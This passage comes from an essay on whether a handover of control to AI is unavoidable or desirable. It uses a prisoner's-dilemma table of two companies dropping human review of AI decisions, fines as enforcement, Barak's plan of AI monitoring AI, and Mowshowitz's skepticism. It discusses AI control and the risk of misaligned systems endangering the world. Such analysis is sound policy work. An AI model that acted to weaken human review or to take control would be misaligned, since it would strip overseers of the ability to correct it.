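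So far, formal work has addressed only related questions. The population model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, for example, examines what happens to aligned AIs after human control ends. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. Two of the five risks rated most severe were the concentration of power and competition between AI developers or states. On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. These are informed forecasts, but they don't test any of the links.

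### Competition

Competition could also prevent people from keeping control even if they still have the skill and power to do so. Suppose two companies each have people review what their AIs decide. Reviewing is slow, so if only one company stops, it wins customers from the other. If both stop, neither gains customers, and both suffer from the resulting accidents. The table gives one company's yearly profit, in invented numbers.

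| | The rival keeps reviewing | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps reviewing | 50 | 20 |
| The company stops | 70 | 35 |

The company earns more by stopping its reviews, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both stop and earn 35 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had continued. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

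Mowshowitz sees not building superintelligence as the only stable and better alternative to handover. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that betting on machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal.

Boaz Barak, by contrast, argues that people could stay in charge of AI systems much more capable than themselves, as a police force can keep order without being stronger than all criminals combined. He proposes monitoring AI with AI, so that aligned systems would use their lead to keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world.

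But the plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. So he and Mowshowitz differ less than it seems, since both think people have to restrain the AI race to stay in charge. Barak thinks slower progress and better monitoring might be enough, while Mowshowitz suspects this amounts to improving today's methods and hoping for the best.

In the example of the two companies, a limit would have to make each company better off if it keeps reviewing. A fine of 25 for stopping does this if offenders are always caught. A company that stops then gets 45 instead of 70 when its rival keeps reviewing, and 10 instead of 35 when its rival stops too. If some offenders escape, the regulator must catch more than 80% of them for a fine of 25 to work, whereas with a fine of 100, more than 20% is enough. It therefore matters that governments can see what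 AI companies are doing. Mowshowitz cites a proposal by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, that companies report how much of their AI development they have automated.

So competition makes human control unstable when nobody enforces it, but it doesn't make control impossible. Enforcement is harder between countries, because no regulator has authority over them, and a state that suspects its rival of cheating may cheat first. Mowshowitz's conclusion is also limited to the plans proposed so far. It is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it can't rule out a plan nobody has thought of yet.

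### Unavoidable and good

Even if competition did make a handover unavoidable, that would not make it good. In the example, competition reliably leads both companies to earn 35 each when each could have earned 50. An irrevocable handover was a loss overall in most versions of the worked calculation, and it could still be a loss if everyone had been pushed into it.

Even if a cancer patient is certain to die of her illness, her choices still matter, and the certainty does not make her death good. She can decide how to spend her remaining time and whether to have treatment that would extend it. Similarly, if a handover of control to AI were inevitable, people could still affect when it happened, what limits the AI accepted and who had a say. At most, inevitability would excuse someone for failing to prevent the handover, but not for speeding it up.

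Believing that something is unavoidable can help bring it about. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a financially sound bank that fails because its customers think it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. A company that expects its rivals to stop reviewing their AIs has a similar reason to stop first. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says some people in San Francisco's AI industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. Bank customers could not solve their problem individually either. Governments largely solved it by insuring deposits, so nobody had to withdraw their money before everyone else.
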